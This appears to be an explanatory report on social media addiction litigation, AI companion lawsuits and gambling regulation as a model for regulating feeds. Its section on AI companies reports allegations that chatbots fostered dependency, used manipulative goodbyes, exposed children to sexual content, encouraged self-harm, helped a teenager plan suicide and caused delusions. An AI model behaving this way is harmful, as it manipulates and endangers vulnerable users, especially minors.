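The best-known expert for K.G.M. was Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who treats addiction. According to Fox Business' *Stanford psychiatrist testifies in California trial*, she defined addiction as "continued, compulsive use of a substance or a behavior despite harm". That definition does not require tolerance or withdrawal, the two symptoms that are hardest to establish for feeds. She said that infinite scroll and personalised algorithms stimulate dopamine release, that notifications trigger cravings, and that posts which vanish after 24 hours make people afraid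 of missing something. Swift (2026) reports in *Plaintiff's addiction expert faces Meta cross-examination in social media trial* that she identified nine features of Instagram and YouTube as potentially addictive.

Fox Business reports that Lembke compared social media to a drug. The comparison with gambling appears in Fortune's report on the verdict, *A court just ruled that tech addiction is real—and dangerous* (Stoller, 2026). After summarising Lembke's views, the report states that brain scans of people with gaming or social media disorders show changes similar to those in gambling addiction. This is weak evidence for a case about feeds, because most of the relevant scans are of gamers.

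Google's lawyer told the jury in his opening argument that YouTube wasn't social media and that using it wasn't an addiction. Meta blamed K.G.M.'s turbulent home life. Its lawyer played videos she had made of her mother yelling at her, and nearly 20 times asked her to look at a transcript of her earlier sworn testimony, which contradicted some of her answers (Fortune, 2026). Meta also said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. One former therapist testified that it had contributed, which was compatible with Meta's point but more useful to K.G.M., since she only had to show a contribution.

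The lack of a DSM diagnosis for social media addiction mattered most here. The only professional who had diagnosed K.G.M. with it was the psychiatrist Kara Bagot, one of the plaintiffs' experts. California Insider's *Defense Pushes Back on Plaintiff’s Addiction Narrative in Landmark Social Media Trial* reports that the therapists who had treated K.G.M. were more reluctant to use a diagnosis that isn't in the DSM. If it had been in the manual, one of them might have looked for it years before the lawsuit, and a diagnosis from someone with no stake in the case would have been far more persuasive.

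Lembke answered this by testifying that people seldom recognise their own social media addiction, and that a therapist without training in addiction may spend a lot of time on other things. That is plausible, because clinicians often missed gambling problems too. But it also makes the diagnosis hard to refute, since its defenders can always say that a therapist who finds no addiction lacks the training.

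YouTube's more specific defence was that, according to its data, K.G.M. had watched an average of about one minute a day of YouTube Shorts, the part of the service with an endless feed, since Shorts launched in 2020. However, she had used YouTube more when she was younger, and her lawyers also objected to autoplay.

### What the jurors had to find

The jurors answered the same questions about each company. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta contains seven questions, which provide two separate ways to find the company liable.

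The first route was negligent design:

- Was Meta negligent in designing or operating Instagram?
- Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

The other was failure to warn:

- Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was dangerous or likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
- Did it know, or should it have known, that users wouldn't realise this?
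- Did it fail to warn them adequately?
- Would a reasonable company have warned them?
- Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

The jurors answered yes to all seven questions, none of which mentions addiction or any psychiatric disorder. K.G.M. argued that the design had harmed her by addicting her, but jurors could vote for her whether or not they accepted this. A juror could have thought, for example, that "addiction" was an exaggeration but that autoplay had made K.G.M. lose a great deal of sleep. Fortune's headline, that a court had ruled tech addiction to be real, is therefore wrong.

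The standard of causation also helped her, because a substantial factor doesn't have to be the only cause, or even the main one. The jury could believe everything Meta said about her family and still decide that Instagram had made things materially worse. The jurors only had to decide what had more likely than not happened to one person, whereas psychiatrists deciding whether to recognise a new disorder need evidence about many patients.

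The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. It then found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which requires clear and convincing evidence, and added $3 million in punitive damages in the same proportions. In total, Meta's share is $4.2 million and YouTube's is $1.8 million. Nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies.

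In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and Google said YouTube would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). Goldman expects the companies to argue that Section 230 and the First Amendment protect the way they arrange posts, that product liability law was made for physical products and injuries, and that K.G.M. didn't properly prove causation, given her earlier traumas. Dickinson thinks the appeal will be decided on the legal arguments, because appeals courts usually defer to juries on the facts. The companies could therefore win without any court deciding whether social media is addictive.

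### Later trials

No other personal injury case had produced a verdict by early November 2026. The next two teenagers whose cases the courts had chosen for trial either settled or dropped their claims, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026).

| Case | Main allegations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico v. Meta | Misleading consumers about safety; creating a public nuisance | Jury imposed $375 million in March; judge added $567 million and safety measures in August |
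| First school district case | Addicting children and so worsening their mental health | All the companies settled before trial |
| Tennessee v. Meta | Concealing harm to young people | Meta settled in August, during the trial |
| California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey v. Meta | Breaking consumer protection laws; collecting children's data | Meta settled in August, during the trial |
| S.J. and K.D.B. v. Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube | Design that caused compulsive use | All four companies had settled by 2 November, during jury selection |

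In the states' cases, the DSM bore more directly on the claim. Reuters' *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (2026) reports that Meta has long argued it couldn't have misled anyone about whether its services were addictive, because social media addiction isn't a recognised psychiatric condition. This would be a fair defence if Meta had said only that there was no such diagnosis, but it is weaker if the company knew from its own research that many teenagers struggled to stop and told parents otherwise. A parent who asks whether an app is addictive wants to know whether her son will be able to put it down, which doesn't depend on whether the DSM lists a diagnosis.

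The Tennessee trial began in Nashville in July and came close to testing this. The state accused Meta of hiding what its research had shown about teenagers' mental health. Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told* reports that a Meta safety executive told the jury she couldn't "rule out" addiction to Instagram but had seen no evidence of anything beyond "problematic use". Two days later a psychologist testified that his field widely accepts that social media can cause behaviour that looks like addiction, and that it was a challenge for 15 to 20 percent of his patients (Law360's *Social Media Use Has Addiction Hallmarks, Meta Jury Told*). The two witnesses may have disagreed more about what to call teenagers' behaviour than about the behaviour itself. Instagram's top data scientist said the company aimed to increase how often teenagers opened the app rather than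 how long they spent on it, but that offers little reassurance if the worry is compulsive checking.

The jury never decided between them, because Meta settled with nearly every state on 26 August. Tennessee expects more than $750 million from the settlement. News reports put the total between $16.68 billion and $18 billion, and the figures differ partly because some include an award to Texas. Meta owes the states $12.19 billion of this unconditionally, over ten years, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). It will pay the rest only if YouTube and TikTok accept similar safety terms and make payments of their own.

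Meta also agreed to a hard cap on children's daily use, an end to push notifications during school hours, limits on displaying "like" counts, and an independent auditor (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). It denied wrongdoing. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because it can't afford even a small chance of an enormous penalty. Meta said the four states in the federal trial were seeking up to $1.4 trillion, though the states suggested a figure closer to $200 billion. So although the settlement changes the product for millions of children, it is poor evidence that anyone was addicted to it.

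New Mexico's victories are stronger evidence against Meta, because a jury and a judge ruled after hearing both sides. But that case also concerned sexual exploitation of children on the platforms, so the findings weren't only about addictive design. In October, Meta received a further $25 billion penalty in New Mexico over privacy and hate speech.

The companies have had some success too. Kuhl removed a negligence allegation from one of the first cases. In April she allowed the companies to present evidence of other possible causes of plaintiffs' problems, including sexual assault, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). The ruling is important because many of the young plaintiffs have had other serious troubles, and some may prefer dropping a claim to describing those troubles to a jury.

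### Suits against AI companies

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent suit over an AI companion after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 following months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. She alleged that he had developed a harmful dependency on the app, but her claims were for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, deceptive practices and wrongful death, none of which required a diagnosis of addiction.

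Character.AI argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument so early in the case. She let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. In January 2026, before the case reached a jury, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states on undisclosed terms. By then, Character.AI had stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

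In the same month that the company settled with those families, Kentucky's attorney general sued it under consumer protection and privacy laws, alleging that its chatbots had exposed children to sexual content and encouraged self-harm. These complaints are mainly about what the chatbots said to children, and they would be just as serious if no child had used the app compulsively.

The lawsuits against OpenAI also combine dependence with other harms. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, alleged that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency and, most seriously, that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three by people who said ChatGPT had caused delusions or other psychological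 harm. The family of Amaurie Lacey, who was 17, explicitly alleged that ChatGPT had caused addiction, as well as depression, and had given him advice on suicide.

K.G.M. needed a theory like addiction because she couldn't sue over the content she had seen. Families suing AI companies can argue that a particular reply caused the harm, because the chatbot's words come from the company's own product. Dependence is therefore often a supporting argument that explains why a teenager kept confiding in a chatbot instead of his parents.

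Someone harmed mainly by the hours she spent chatting would have a case more like K.G.M.'s. Stoller describes Sarah Hill, a 21-year-old who spent so many nights talking to a chatbot that she fell behind in her classes, lied to her parents and failed out of college. She entered a residential clinic near Seattle that charges around $1,000 a day. If someone in her position sued, she would have no DSM diagnosis to rely on, but after K.G.M.'s case she might not need one. She would still have to show that a negligent design had kept her chatting, and the experiments on companions' manipulative goodbyes might help her do so.

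### What a diagnosis has done for gamblers

For more than 40 years gamblers have had the diagnosis that K.G.M. lacked, but it has helped them little in court. Defendants soon began to base insanity defences on it. One was Gary Lewellyn, an Iowa stockbroker accused of embezzling millions to pay for his speculation. In 1983 a federal appeals court refused to let the jury consider the defence, because he hadn't shown that experts generally accepted that the disorder could leave a person unable to obey the law. The following year another appeals court rejected a similar defence from John Torniero, a jewellery store manager accused of taking stolen jewellery across state lines. Even if he couldn't stop gambling, the court saw too little evidence that this had made him unable to stop stealing.

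The DSM warns that a diagnosis doesn't establish that someone meets a legal standard such as disability or lack of criminal responsibility, or how much control the person had over a particular act. The fourth edition gave pathological gambling as an example. The warning is sensible because clinicians write criteria to decide whom to treat, and a man can need treatment for gambling and still be responsible for theft. By the same reasoning, the lack of a DSM listing can't settle a legal question either, which weakens the position of companies that rely on the manual's omission of social media addiction.

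The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which protects disabled people from discrimination by employers and others, excludes "compulsive gambling, kleptomania, or pyromania" from its definition of disability. At the time, the DSM classed all three as impulse-control disorders. In 2013 the manual moved gambling into the same chapter as alcohol problems, but the law still excludes it, even though alcoholism can count as a disability.

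Suits against casinos have mostly failed because courts have held that a casino has no duty to protect customers from their own compulsion. Mark Merrill, a compulsive gambler, sued an Indiana casino for letting him back in after he had asked it to keep him out. In *Merrill v. Trump Indiana* (2003) a federal appeals court held that Indiana law gave him no claim.

*Stevens v. MTR Gaming Group* (2016) is closer to K.G.M.'s case. Scott Stevens had taken millions of dollars from his employer to play slot machines, and he killed himself after losing the money. His widow sued the casino and the maker of the machines, arguing that their design encouraged compulsive gambling. West Virginia's highest court held that neither company had a duty to protect him from gambling compulsively. The state had authorised the machines and regulated them closely, and the judges left it to the legislature to decide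 how to protect gamblers.

Stevens's widow could cite a recognised disorder and a product whose makers choose the odds and the near misses, but she lost before a jury could hear her case. K.G.M. won $6 million without a recognised disorder. The quality of the evidence for addiction can't explain these outcomes. They more likely differed because K.G.M. was a child when she began, whereas casino customers are adults who choose to take a risk, and because no regulator had approved the design of Instagram. Accepting strict regulation may therefore give a company some protection from lawsuits, and this could apply to AI companies that ask for rules.

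Even a gambler who proves that a company owed him a duty can lose on causation. Graham Calvert, an English greyhound trainer, asked the bookmaker William Hill to close his telephone account and bar him for six months, but it let him bet again and he lost about £2 million. In *Calvert v William Hill* (2008), the court accepted that the company had taken on a duty and breached it, but found that he would have ruined himself with another bookmaker anyway. Someone suing over one app could face the same objection if they would otherwise have spent that time on a rival app.

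Personalised offers on betting apps give gamblers new grounds for complaint, but at least one court has so far kept to the older rule. Sam Antar alleged that the online casino BetMGM knew he was a compulsive gambler and kept sending him bonuses to keep him playing. A federal judge in New Jersey dismissed his suit in 2024, finding that because the state already regulates gambling in detail, BetMGM did not owe him the duty he claimed.

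Customers have done better when they allege deception. In Massachusetts, a group sued DraftKings over an advertised $1,000 bonus. To get the full amount, a new customer had to deposit $5,000 and bet $25,000 within 90 days. A state judge let the case proceed in 2024. The customers didn't have to show they were addicted, only that the advertisement would mislead an ordinary person.

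## What gambling regulation does and how well it works

Courts have mostly left the protection of gamblers to regulators, who set rules on who may sell gambling, how fast games may run and sometimes how much a player may lose. A government that wanted to treat feeds or AI companions like gambling would borrow from these rules, some of which work much better than others.

### Most of the rules came before the diagnosis

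Britain first taxed betting in 1926, and Nevada began licensing casinos in 1931. Missouri began letting people bar themselves from its casinos in 1996. Britain's Gambling Act 2005, which still governs the industry, made protecting children and vulnerable people one of the aims of licensing. Throughout this period, the DSM either had no diagnosis for gambling problems or classed them with kleptomania.

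Governments can also act on worries about addiction before psychiatrists agree on a category. In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines, many of them in grocery stores, shopping centres and bus stations, and treatment services were reporting more gamblers who needed help. *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) describes how the government decided to give a state-owned company a monopoly on the machines. Private operators fought the decision up to the supreme court and lost. The old machines were removed in mid-2007, six years before DSM-5 classed gambling disorder as an addiction.

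It is hard to find a gambling rule that a government justified by the reclassification. Nilsson and Jonsson (2023), in *What is addictive in gambling?*, think the reclassification probably affected public awareness and, to some extent, government policy. Sweden may be an example. It added gambling disorder to its health care and social services laws in 2018, according to Håkansson, Karlsson and Widinghoff (2024), in *Treatment seeking for gambling disorder in nationwide register data*. But those laws cover who must help gamblers, not what companies may sell them. When Britain announced stake limits for online slots, the UK government's *New £2 maximum stake for under 25s playing online slots* called these games among the most addictive forms of gambling. The reasons it gave were large losses, long sessions and binge play, which ministers could also have cited before the reclassification.

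Gambling law has loosened in much of the world since 2013. The largest change came in the United States, where in 2018 the Supreme Court let states legalise sports betting. The case was about the limits of federal power over the states, and the DSM played no part in it.

### What changed for patients

Reclassification had more to do with treatment, but the gains there have been modest. Diagnoses of gambling disorder in American medical claims rose by 47 percent between 2016 and 2024, according to an analysis described in Fierce Healthcare's *'The next opioid epidemic'*. Even after that rise, only 5.85 patients in every 100,000 had the diagnosis. If about 1 percent of people have the disorder, roughly one case in 170 appeared in the claims. The rise also coincided with the spread of legal sports betting, so it can't be attributed to reclassification. The National Council for Mental Wellbeing's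 *Chasing the High* reports that clinicians get little or no training in treating gamblers, and that many intake forms still ask about casinos and horse racing rather than gambling on phones.

Insurance cover in the United States is patchy too. The Affordable Care Act requires many health plans to cover treatment for mental health and substance use, but doesn't name gambling disorder. In his *Letter to HHS* (Tonko, 2024), the congressman Paul Tonko told the federal health department that insurers were reportedly refusing to pay for gambling treatment. *Dying Fast*, by the law professor Stacey Tovino, examines coverage under three federal laws and describes a partial victory in some states.

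A DSM listing can affect insurance coverage. One insurer's policy, Excellus BCBS's *Treatment of gambling disorder and other repetitive behaviors*, classes day-hospital treatment for gambling disorder alone as "investigational", which generally means that the insurer won't pay. For other excessive behaviours that involve no drug, it classes all treatment this way unless the patient has another DSM diagnosis. A patient whose only problem was a chatbot would therefore be worse off than a gambler, whose coverage is also limited.

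### A few customers provide most of the revenue

Gambling is hard to regulate partly because the customers most at risk are often the most profitable. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* (Forrest and McHale, 2024) analysed records from about 140,000 British online accounts at seven companies for the year ending in June 2019. The top 1 percent of customers by amount staked, who had each staked more than £70,000, supplied 37 percent of the companies' revenue. The top 5 percent supplied two thirds, and the bottom half supplied 0.5 percent.

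If these companies persuaded their top 1 percent of customers to lose half as much, revenue would fall by almost 19 percent. To make up the difference, the bottom half would have to lose about 38 times as much as before. A company can't easily replace heavy gamblers with a larger number of casual ones, and if it restrains them while its rivals don't, it may lose them to those rivals.

Some heavy gamblers are rich and in control, so these figures don't give the share of revenue that comes from people with gambling problems. Estimates of that share vary widely:

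| Place and type of gambling | Who supplied the money | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, all gambling | People with problem gambling | 19% of spending |
| Ontario, all gambling | Moderate and severe problem gamblers | 35% of revenue |
| Ontario, machines | Problem gamblers | 60% of revenue |
| Connecticut, sports betting | Problem gamblers | About 50% of revenue |
| Worldwide, all gambling | People gambling at harmful levels | About 60% of losses |

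The Finnish figure comes from *Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, and the worldwide figure comes from the World Health Organization's *Gambling* (2024). The other figures come second-hand from two websites critical of the industry, in Stop Predatory Gambling's *The demographic sources of Ontario gambling revenue* and in *Half Of Sports Betting Revenue Comes From Problem Gamblers*.

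The estimates vary partly because definitions differ, and "harmful levels" includes many people who would not get a diagnosis. They also rely on gamblers' memories. In a study of 514 Australian online bettors cited by Forrest and McHale, only 4 percent could report their result for the past 30 days to within 10 percent of the true figure. People with gambling problems were 2.8 percent of gamblers in the Finnish survey. The safest conclusion is that they supply a far larger share of revenue than their numbers would suggest, and that this share is higher for machines than for gambling as a whole.

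### Licences, age checks and self-exclusion

Licensed gambling companies must follow the regulator's rules on matters such as checking customers' ages. If they don't, the regulator can fine them or close them down by taking away their licences. However, customers can use unlicensed companies instead, particularly online.

Norway tried to win such customers back in 2014, when the state company launched its own online casino games with compulsory personal loss limits. Engebø and colleagues cite a survey that followed players from 2013 to 2015. Half of those who played online casino games in 2013 had stopped by 2015, and half of the rest were playing the state company's games. But the share of Norwegians who played any online casino-type game rose from an average of 1.6 percent in 2008–2013 to 5.6 percent in 2014–2018. A safer legal product can draw people away from foreign websites, but it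 can also attract people who would not otherwise have played.

Age limits also fail to stop some minors from gambling. The National Council for Mental Wellbeing cites a 2021 review in which roughly 6 to 16 percent of adolescents had gambled online in the past year. The figure might have been much higher without the limits, but this is largely untested because hardly any government has removed them.

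Self-exclusion lets people block their own access to gambling while they are calm, which makes it harder to gamble on impulse later. In Britain, registering with GAMSTOP blocks someone from every licensed gambling website for six months, a year or five years. The scheme took 10,344 registrations in May 2025, and about 47 percent of exclusions are for five years, according to *Responsible Gambling Statistics 2026* (2026), a compilation by the software vendor Track360. These figures don't show how much self-exclusion reduces gambling, since some people may move to unlicensed sites and others might have stopped anyway. Self-exclusion also does nothing for people who don't think they have a problem.

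### Three British rules for machines and slots

Britain has changed its rules on machine-style games three times since 2019. The first change, in April 2019, cut the maximum stake on fixed-odds betting terminals from £100 to £2. These are touchscreen machines in betting shops, on which people could bet on roulette every 20 seconds. The next most popular machines already had a £2 limit, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Betting machine stakes cut to £2*. At the old maximum stake, a player could bet £18,000 an hour. On a roulette wheel with one zero, the house keeps a thirty-seventh of all stakes on average, so the expected loss was about £490 an hour. At the new maximum, it fell below £10 an hour.

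The University of Birmingham's *Harmful impacts of gambling* reports that revenue from fixed-odds betting terminals (FOBTs) fell by 45 percent after the maximum stake was cut in April 2019. The immediate effect may have been larger. *Money lost to addictive FOBTs drops dramatically*, a summary of official figures by the Christian Institute, a campaign group, gives losses of over £1.1 billion in the year before the cut and £624 million in the year to September 2019. Half of that second year came before the cut, so if people kept losing at the old rate until April, they lost less than £100 million in the next six months. Some of them probably switched to other games, however, and neither source measures how many people stopped having gambling problems.

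The second change, in October 2021, dealt with the design of online slots. Each spin now had to last at least 2.5 seconds, and companies could no longer offer autoplay or celebrate a return smaller than the stake, which is the disguised loss that misleads players about how often they win. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* compares the six months before and after:

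| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Slots sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Accounts losing over £50 a month | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Accounts losing over £1,000 a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Spins with a stake over £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |

This is at best a small effect on the intensity of play, though the Commission, which regulates gambling in Britain, considers it positive. Because people played more sessions in total, the number lasting over an hour rose by about 6 percent. The comparison is also between a summer and a winter, and it has no group of players whom the rules didn't affect. The rules may still have helped players understand what they were losing, as the experiment on disguised losses suggests, but they didn't make people lose much less.

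The third change capped the stake on online slots at £5 a spin from April 2025, and at £2 for people aged 18 to 24 from May, as the Gambling Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance* sets out. Slots revenue still grew, reaching £773 million in the first quarter of 2026, 12 percent more than a year earlier, according to *UK online gambling yield rises 7% to £1.55 billion in Q1 2026* (2026), a summary of the regulator's data by the website AlienWP. Sessions of over an hour fell by 12 percent while total sessions rose by 18 percent.

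The betting-terminal cut had a much larger effect on revenue, probably because it banned stakes that people often used. Online, only about one spin in thirty was above £2 even before the limit, so a £5 cap left nearly all play unchanged. Revenue might still have grown faster without the cap. Sutcliffe (2026), in *Evaluation update*, announced that the Commission planned to publish an evaluation of the stake limits and several other reforms by the end of 2026. DCMS's *Government response to consultation on proposals* explains that the government designed the limits to work alongside financial checks and safer game design, so the effects of the reforms will be hard to separate.

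### Limits on deposits and losses

A stake limit slows losses, while a deposit or loss limit caps them. Germany limits online sports betting deposits to €1,000 a month across all licensed companies combined. Belgium's limit of €200 a week applies to each website separately, so a Belgian who uses five websites can deposit €1,000 a week.

Sweden imposed a temporary deposit cap on online casino games during the pandemic. *Two-resolution state modelling of intermittent online gambling activity* (2026) compares gambling records from this period with predictions based on earlier patterns. Deposits and the total amount bet per player-day were both about 55 percent lower than predicted, but the share of days on which people gambled was only 8 percent lower. This is consistent with people continuing to play but with less money. The paper doesn't attribute the difference to the cap, and the pandemic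 disrupted gambling in other ways.

Finland provides stronger evidence, though the pandemic complicates it too. From 2020 the state monopoly removed 43 percent of its slot machines. In 2021 it required players to identify themselves, and then applied compulsory loss limits to the remaining machines. *Availability restrictions and mandatory precommitment in land-based gambling* (Marionneau, Selin and colleagues, 2024) analysed weekly sales from 2019 to mid-2022, using an index where sales in early 2019 equal 100. It estimated that compulsory identification reduced total gambling by 9.3 points and the loss limits by another 9.2. Closing the machines during the pandemic reduced it by 15 points while the closures lasted.

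People didn't replace the lost machine play by gambling online with the monopoly, at least in the long run. They could have moved to foreign websites, which the monopoly's sales figures don't cover. Identification by itself barred nobody from playing, but it may have put off people who gambled on a whim at the supermarket or didn't want a record of it.

### Taking gambling away and adding it

Norway's removal of slot machines is the closest thing to a nationwide experiment. In the twice-yearly surveys that Engebø and colleagues analysed, the average share of people who had played the machines fell from 18.7 percent in 2005–2007 to 1.5 percent in 2008–2013. The share who gambled at all fell from 82 to 76 percent. Use of foreign gambling websites rose only from 3.6 to 4.2 percent, so most people who gave up the machines didn't move there. Replacement machines arrived from 2009, but there were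 only about a fifth as many, and players needed a personal card that enforced a loss limit.

It is less certain that the ban helped people with serious problems. *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) followed 1,293 people who had played the machines and found less gambling and fewer problems after the ban, even among the most active players. But SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, found no significant change in gambling among people who already had a problem. Science Norway describes a study in which the share of slot players among gamblers seeking treatment fell from a majority to a third. The same researchers found that sports and online betting had become more common among these patients. Removing a product may be more effective at preventing new gambling problems than at curing existing ones.

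Smaller cuts in supply have done less. *Using the Synthetic Control Method*, a study of gambling bans and crime, reports that after South Australia removed 2,168 machines but left many others in place, only 7.5 percent of 400 people surveyed had changed their gambling. In South Dakota, by contrast, the number of people seeking help fell rapidly when gambling machines were shut down for three months and rose again when the machines came back, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation.

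By contrast, the United States has loosened its rules since the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling on sports betting. Such betting was legal in 39 states and Washington, D.C., by the end of 2025, and Americans legally bet a record $167 billion that year, up from $4.9 billion in 2017, according to *Podcast advertising by online sports betting platforms and alcohol brands, 2024-2025*. *Clinical Outcomes and Predictors of Improvement With Virtual Behavioral Health Care* reports that 94 percent of the money bet in 2023 went through online services, and that internet searches for help with gambling had risen by 23 percent since the ruling.

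Some of those bets replaced illegal ones, which no official figure for 2017 would include. Bankruptcies are a better sign of harm, since people don't file for bankruptcy merely because an activity has become legal and visible. MindSite News' *New Report Finds Online Gambling is Undermining Mental and Financial Health* (2026) cites research that found 28 percent more personal bankruptcy filings in states that legalised sports betting than in states that didn't. Part of that gap could reflect other differences between the states. Still, the finding fits the Norwegian evidence that easier access means more gambling, and it comes from records rather than questionnaires.

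### Warnings and marketing

Warnings are cheap and popular with the industry. For years British betting advertisements carried the slogan "When the fun stops, stop", but researchers found that it didn't make people bet less. Messages that interrupt a game have a better record, perhaps because they also force a pause. They do especially well when they tell players how much time and money they have spent.

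Limits on marketing look more promising. Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026), in *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, recruited regular Australian bettors who were willing to stop receiving emails, texts and app notifications from betting companies. They randomly assigned some to opt out and the rest to keep receiving the messages, then surveyed everyone every other day for two weeks. People who opted out placed 23 percent fewer bets, spent 39 percent less and reported 67 percent fewer harms, such as feeling distressed about their betting.

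Those effects are large for unsubscribing from some messages, and are probably overestimated. The researchers dropped 151 people who had agreed to opt out but didn't send proof, more than half of those assigned to do so. That left 96 people to compare with 131 who had not needed to prove anything. Someone organised enough to unsubscribe from every company and send in screenshots may also be better at controlling their betting. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory. Repeating the study and counting everyone, including those who never sent proof, would settle the question fairly cheaply.

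### Duties to step in, and levies

Britain also requires online companies to identify customers at risk of harm and act, for example by contacting them, checking what they can afford or closing their accounts. The companies already have the records to do this, but acting on them means losing revenue from the customers who spend the most. Forrest and McHale report that between 2017 and March 2023 the regulator imposed £188 million in penalties, typically on companies that had failed to assess customers losing large amounts.

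The penalties seem to have changed how companies behave. According to regulator figures that Forrest and McHale cite, the number of customers losing more than £500 a month fell by 8 percent, and one large company cut high spenders' share of its income from 19 to 5 percent over three years. Companies' revenue fell by about 16 percent even though they had more active accounts. But the companies also expected stricter laws at the time, and nobody knows how many of the customers they turned away gambled elsewhere.

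Levies make the industry pay for some of the damage. Britain long relied on voluntary contributions, which *Gambling Disorder in the United Kingdom* criticises because many universities and clinicians could not accept money that depended on the industry. Research also had very little independent funding, years after DSM-5 had classed gambling disorder as an addiction. In April 2025 the government introduced a compulsory levy of up to 1.1 percent of companies' gambling revenue, to raise about £100 million a year for treatment, prevention and research. Companies no longer control the money, but the amount raised still depends on how much gamblers lose.

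### Whose responsibility?

Many of these tools are part of what the industry calls "responsible gambling". The company provides information, optional limits and a helpline number, and the player decides whether to use them. Defenders of this approach can point out that most gamblers suffer no serious harm and that adults may spend their money as they like. They also warn that overly strict rules will drive heavy gamblers to unlicensed websites that offer no protection.

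The public-health approach targets gambling products and their availability for everyone. It often draws on the total consumption model, which researchers first developed for alcohol. According to this model, the number of people with serious problems rises and falls with the total amount a population gambles. The World Health Organization supports this approach. It judges responsible-gambling measures "typically ineffective, particularly where the uptake of measures is optional", and objects that they blame the people who suffer harm (*World Health Organization gambling fact sheet*). Hibai González of the University of Barcelona told Science Media Centre Spain that responsible gambling had dominated the debate for more than two decades.

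The evidence on what works favours the public-health side. The largest changes followed measures that players couldn't decline, such as Norway's removal of machines and Britain's cut in terminal stakes. Fewer players than feared went to gamble elsewhere in Norway, though its state monopoly may make this easier to prevent than in a competitive market. But evidence can't settle how much to inconvenience people who have no problem in order to protect those who do.

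The diagnosis doesn't settle this dispute and may even help the industry. If gambling disorder is an illness that affects 1 percent of people, a company can blame the illness rather than its product. The best reply is the revenue figures, which suggest that the business depends heavily on people who gamble too much.

### Rules that need a stake

Several of the most effective gambling rules limit money, and they have no direct equivalent for products on which users bet nothing. A feed takes no stakes or deposits, so stake caps, restrictions on deposits, checks on whether users can afford their losses, and the ban on celebrating disguised losses would not apply. Regulators could limit spending on a companion app's subscriptions and extras, but for most users the spending isn't what does the harm.

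A daily time limit is the nearest substitute for a loss limit, but hours of use are a poorer sign of harm than money lost. A time limit is also harder to enforce across companies, because someone who reaches it on one app can open another without leaving a record, whereas deposits go through banks and payment firms under the customer's real name.

Age checks, self-exclusion, marketing limits, duties to intervene and bans on autoplay don't depend on users staking money, so they could also apply to AI companions and feeds. The commercial incentives would differ, however. A bookmaker earns more when a customer loses more, but a companion app with a flat monthly fee earns the same from someone who chats for ten hours a day as from someone who chats for ten minutes, and the heavier user costs far more to serve. Such a company wants customers to keep subscribing, but gains little from the extra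 hours unless it also sells advertising or charges by use.

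## Laws for addictive feeds and AI companions

Legislators have begun to regulate feeds and AI companions before psychiatrists have decided whether either is addictive. Some laws use the word "addictive", while others refer to emotional dependence, manipulation or the safety of children. The wording determines what companies have to change, and sometimes what a government has to prove when a company challenges the law.

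### Personalised feeds in New York and California

New York passed its Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act in June 2024, and California passed a similar law, SB 976, three months later. Both bar companies from showing an "addictive feed" to anyone under 18 without a parent's consent. Children can still have accounts and see posts from people they follow.

*Companion chatbots* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a later bill, gives California's definition of an addictive feed. The term covers a service, or part of one, that recommends or prioritises users' posts at least partly based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device, with exceptions such as search results. New York's definition is nearly the same.

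The definition contains no test of addiction. It covers a personalised feed that a child uses for two minutes a day and never thinks about again, but not an endless chronological feed of accounts she follows, even if she scrolls through it until 3 a.m. Guess and colleagues found that personalised feeds keep people on Facebook and Instagram for longer, but that alone doesn't make them addictive.

The definition also leaves out AI companions, because a chatbot's replies aren't posts that users have made or shared. A feed of videos generated by the company's own AI might fall outside it for the same reason.

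Both laws restrict notifications about these feeds between midnight and 6 a.m., and California's also restricts them during school hours. California limits children to one hour a day on these feeds by default, though parents can change the limit. New York can fine companies up to $5,000 per violation, but its ban takes effect only 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules. Her September 2025 draft would cover platforms whose users spend at least a fifth of their time on addictive feeds. That threshold measures the feed's importance to the platform, so a platform could meet it even if no users had trouble leaving the feed.

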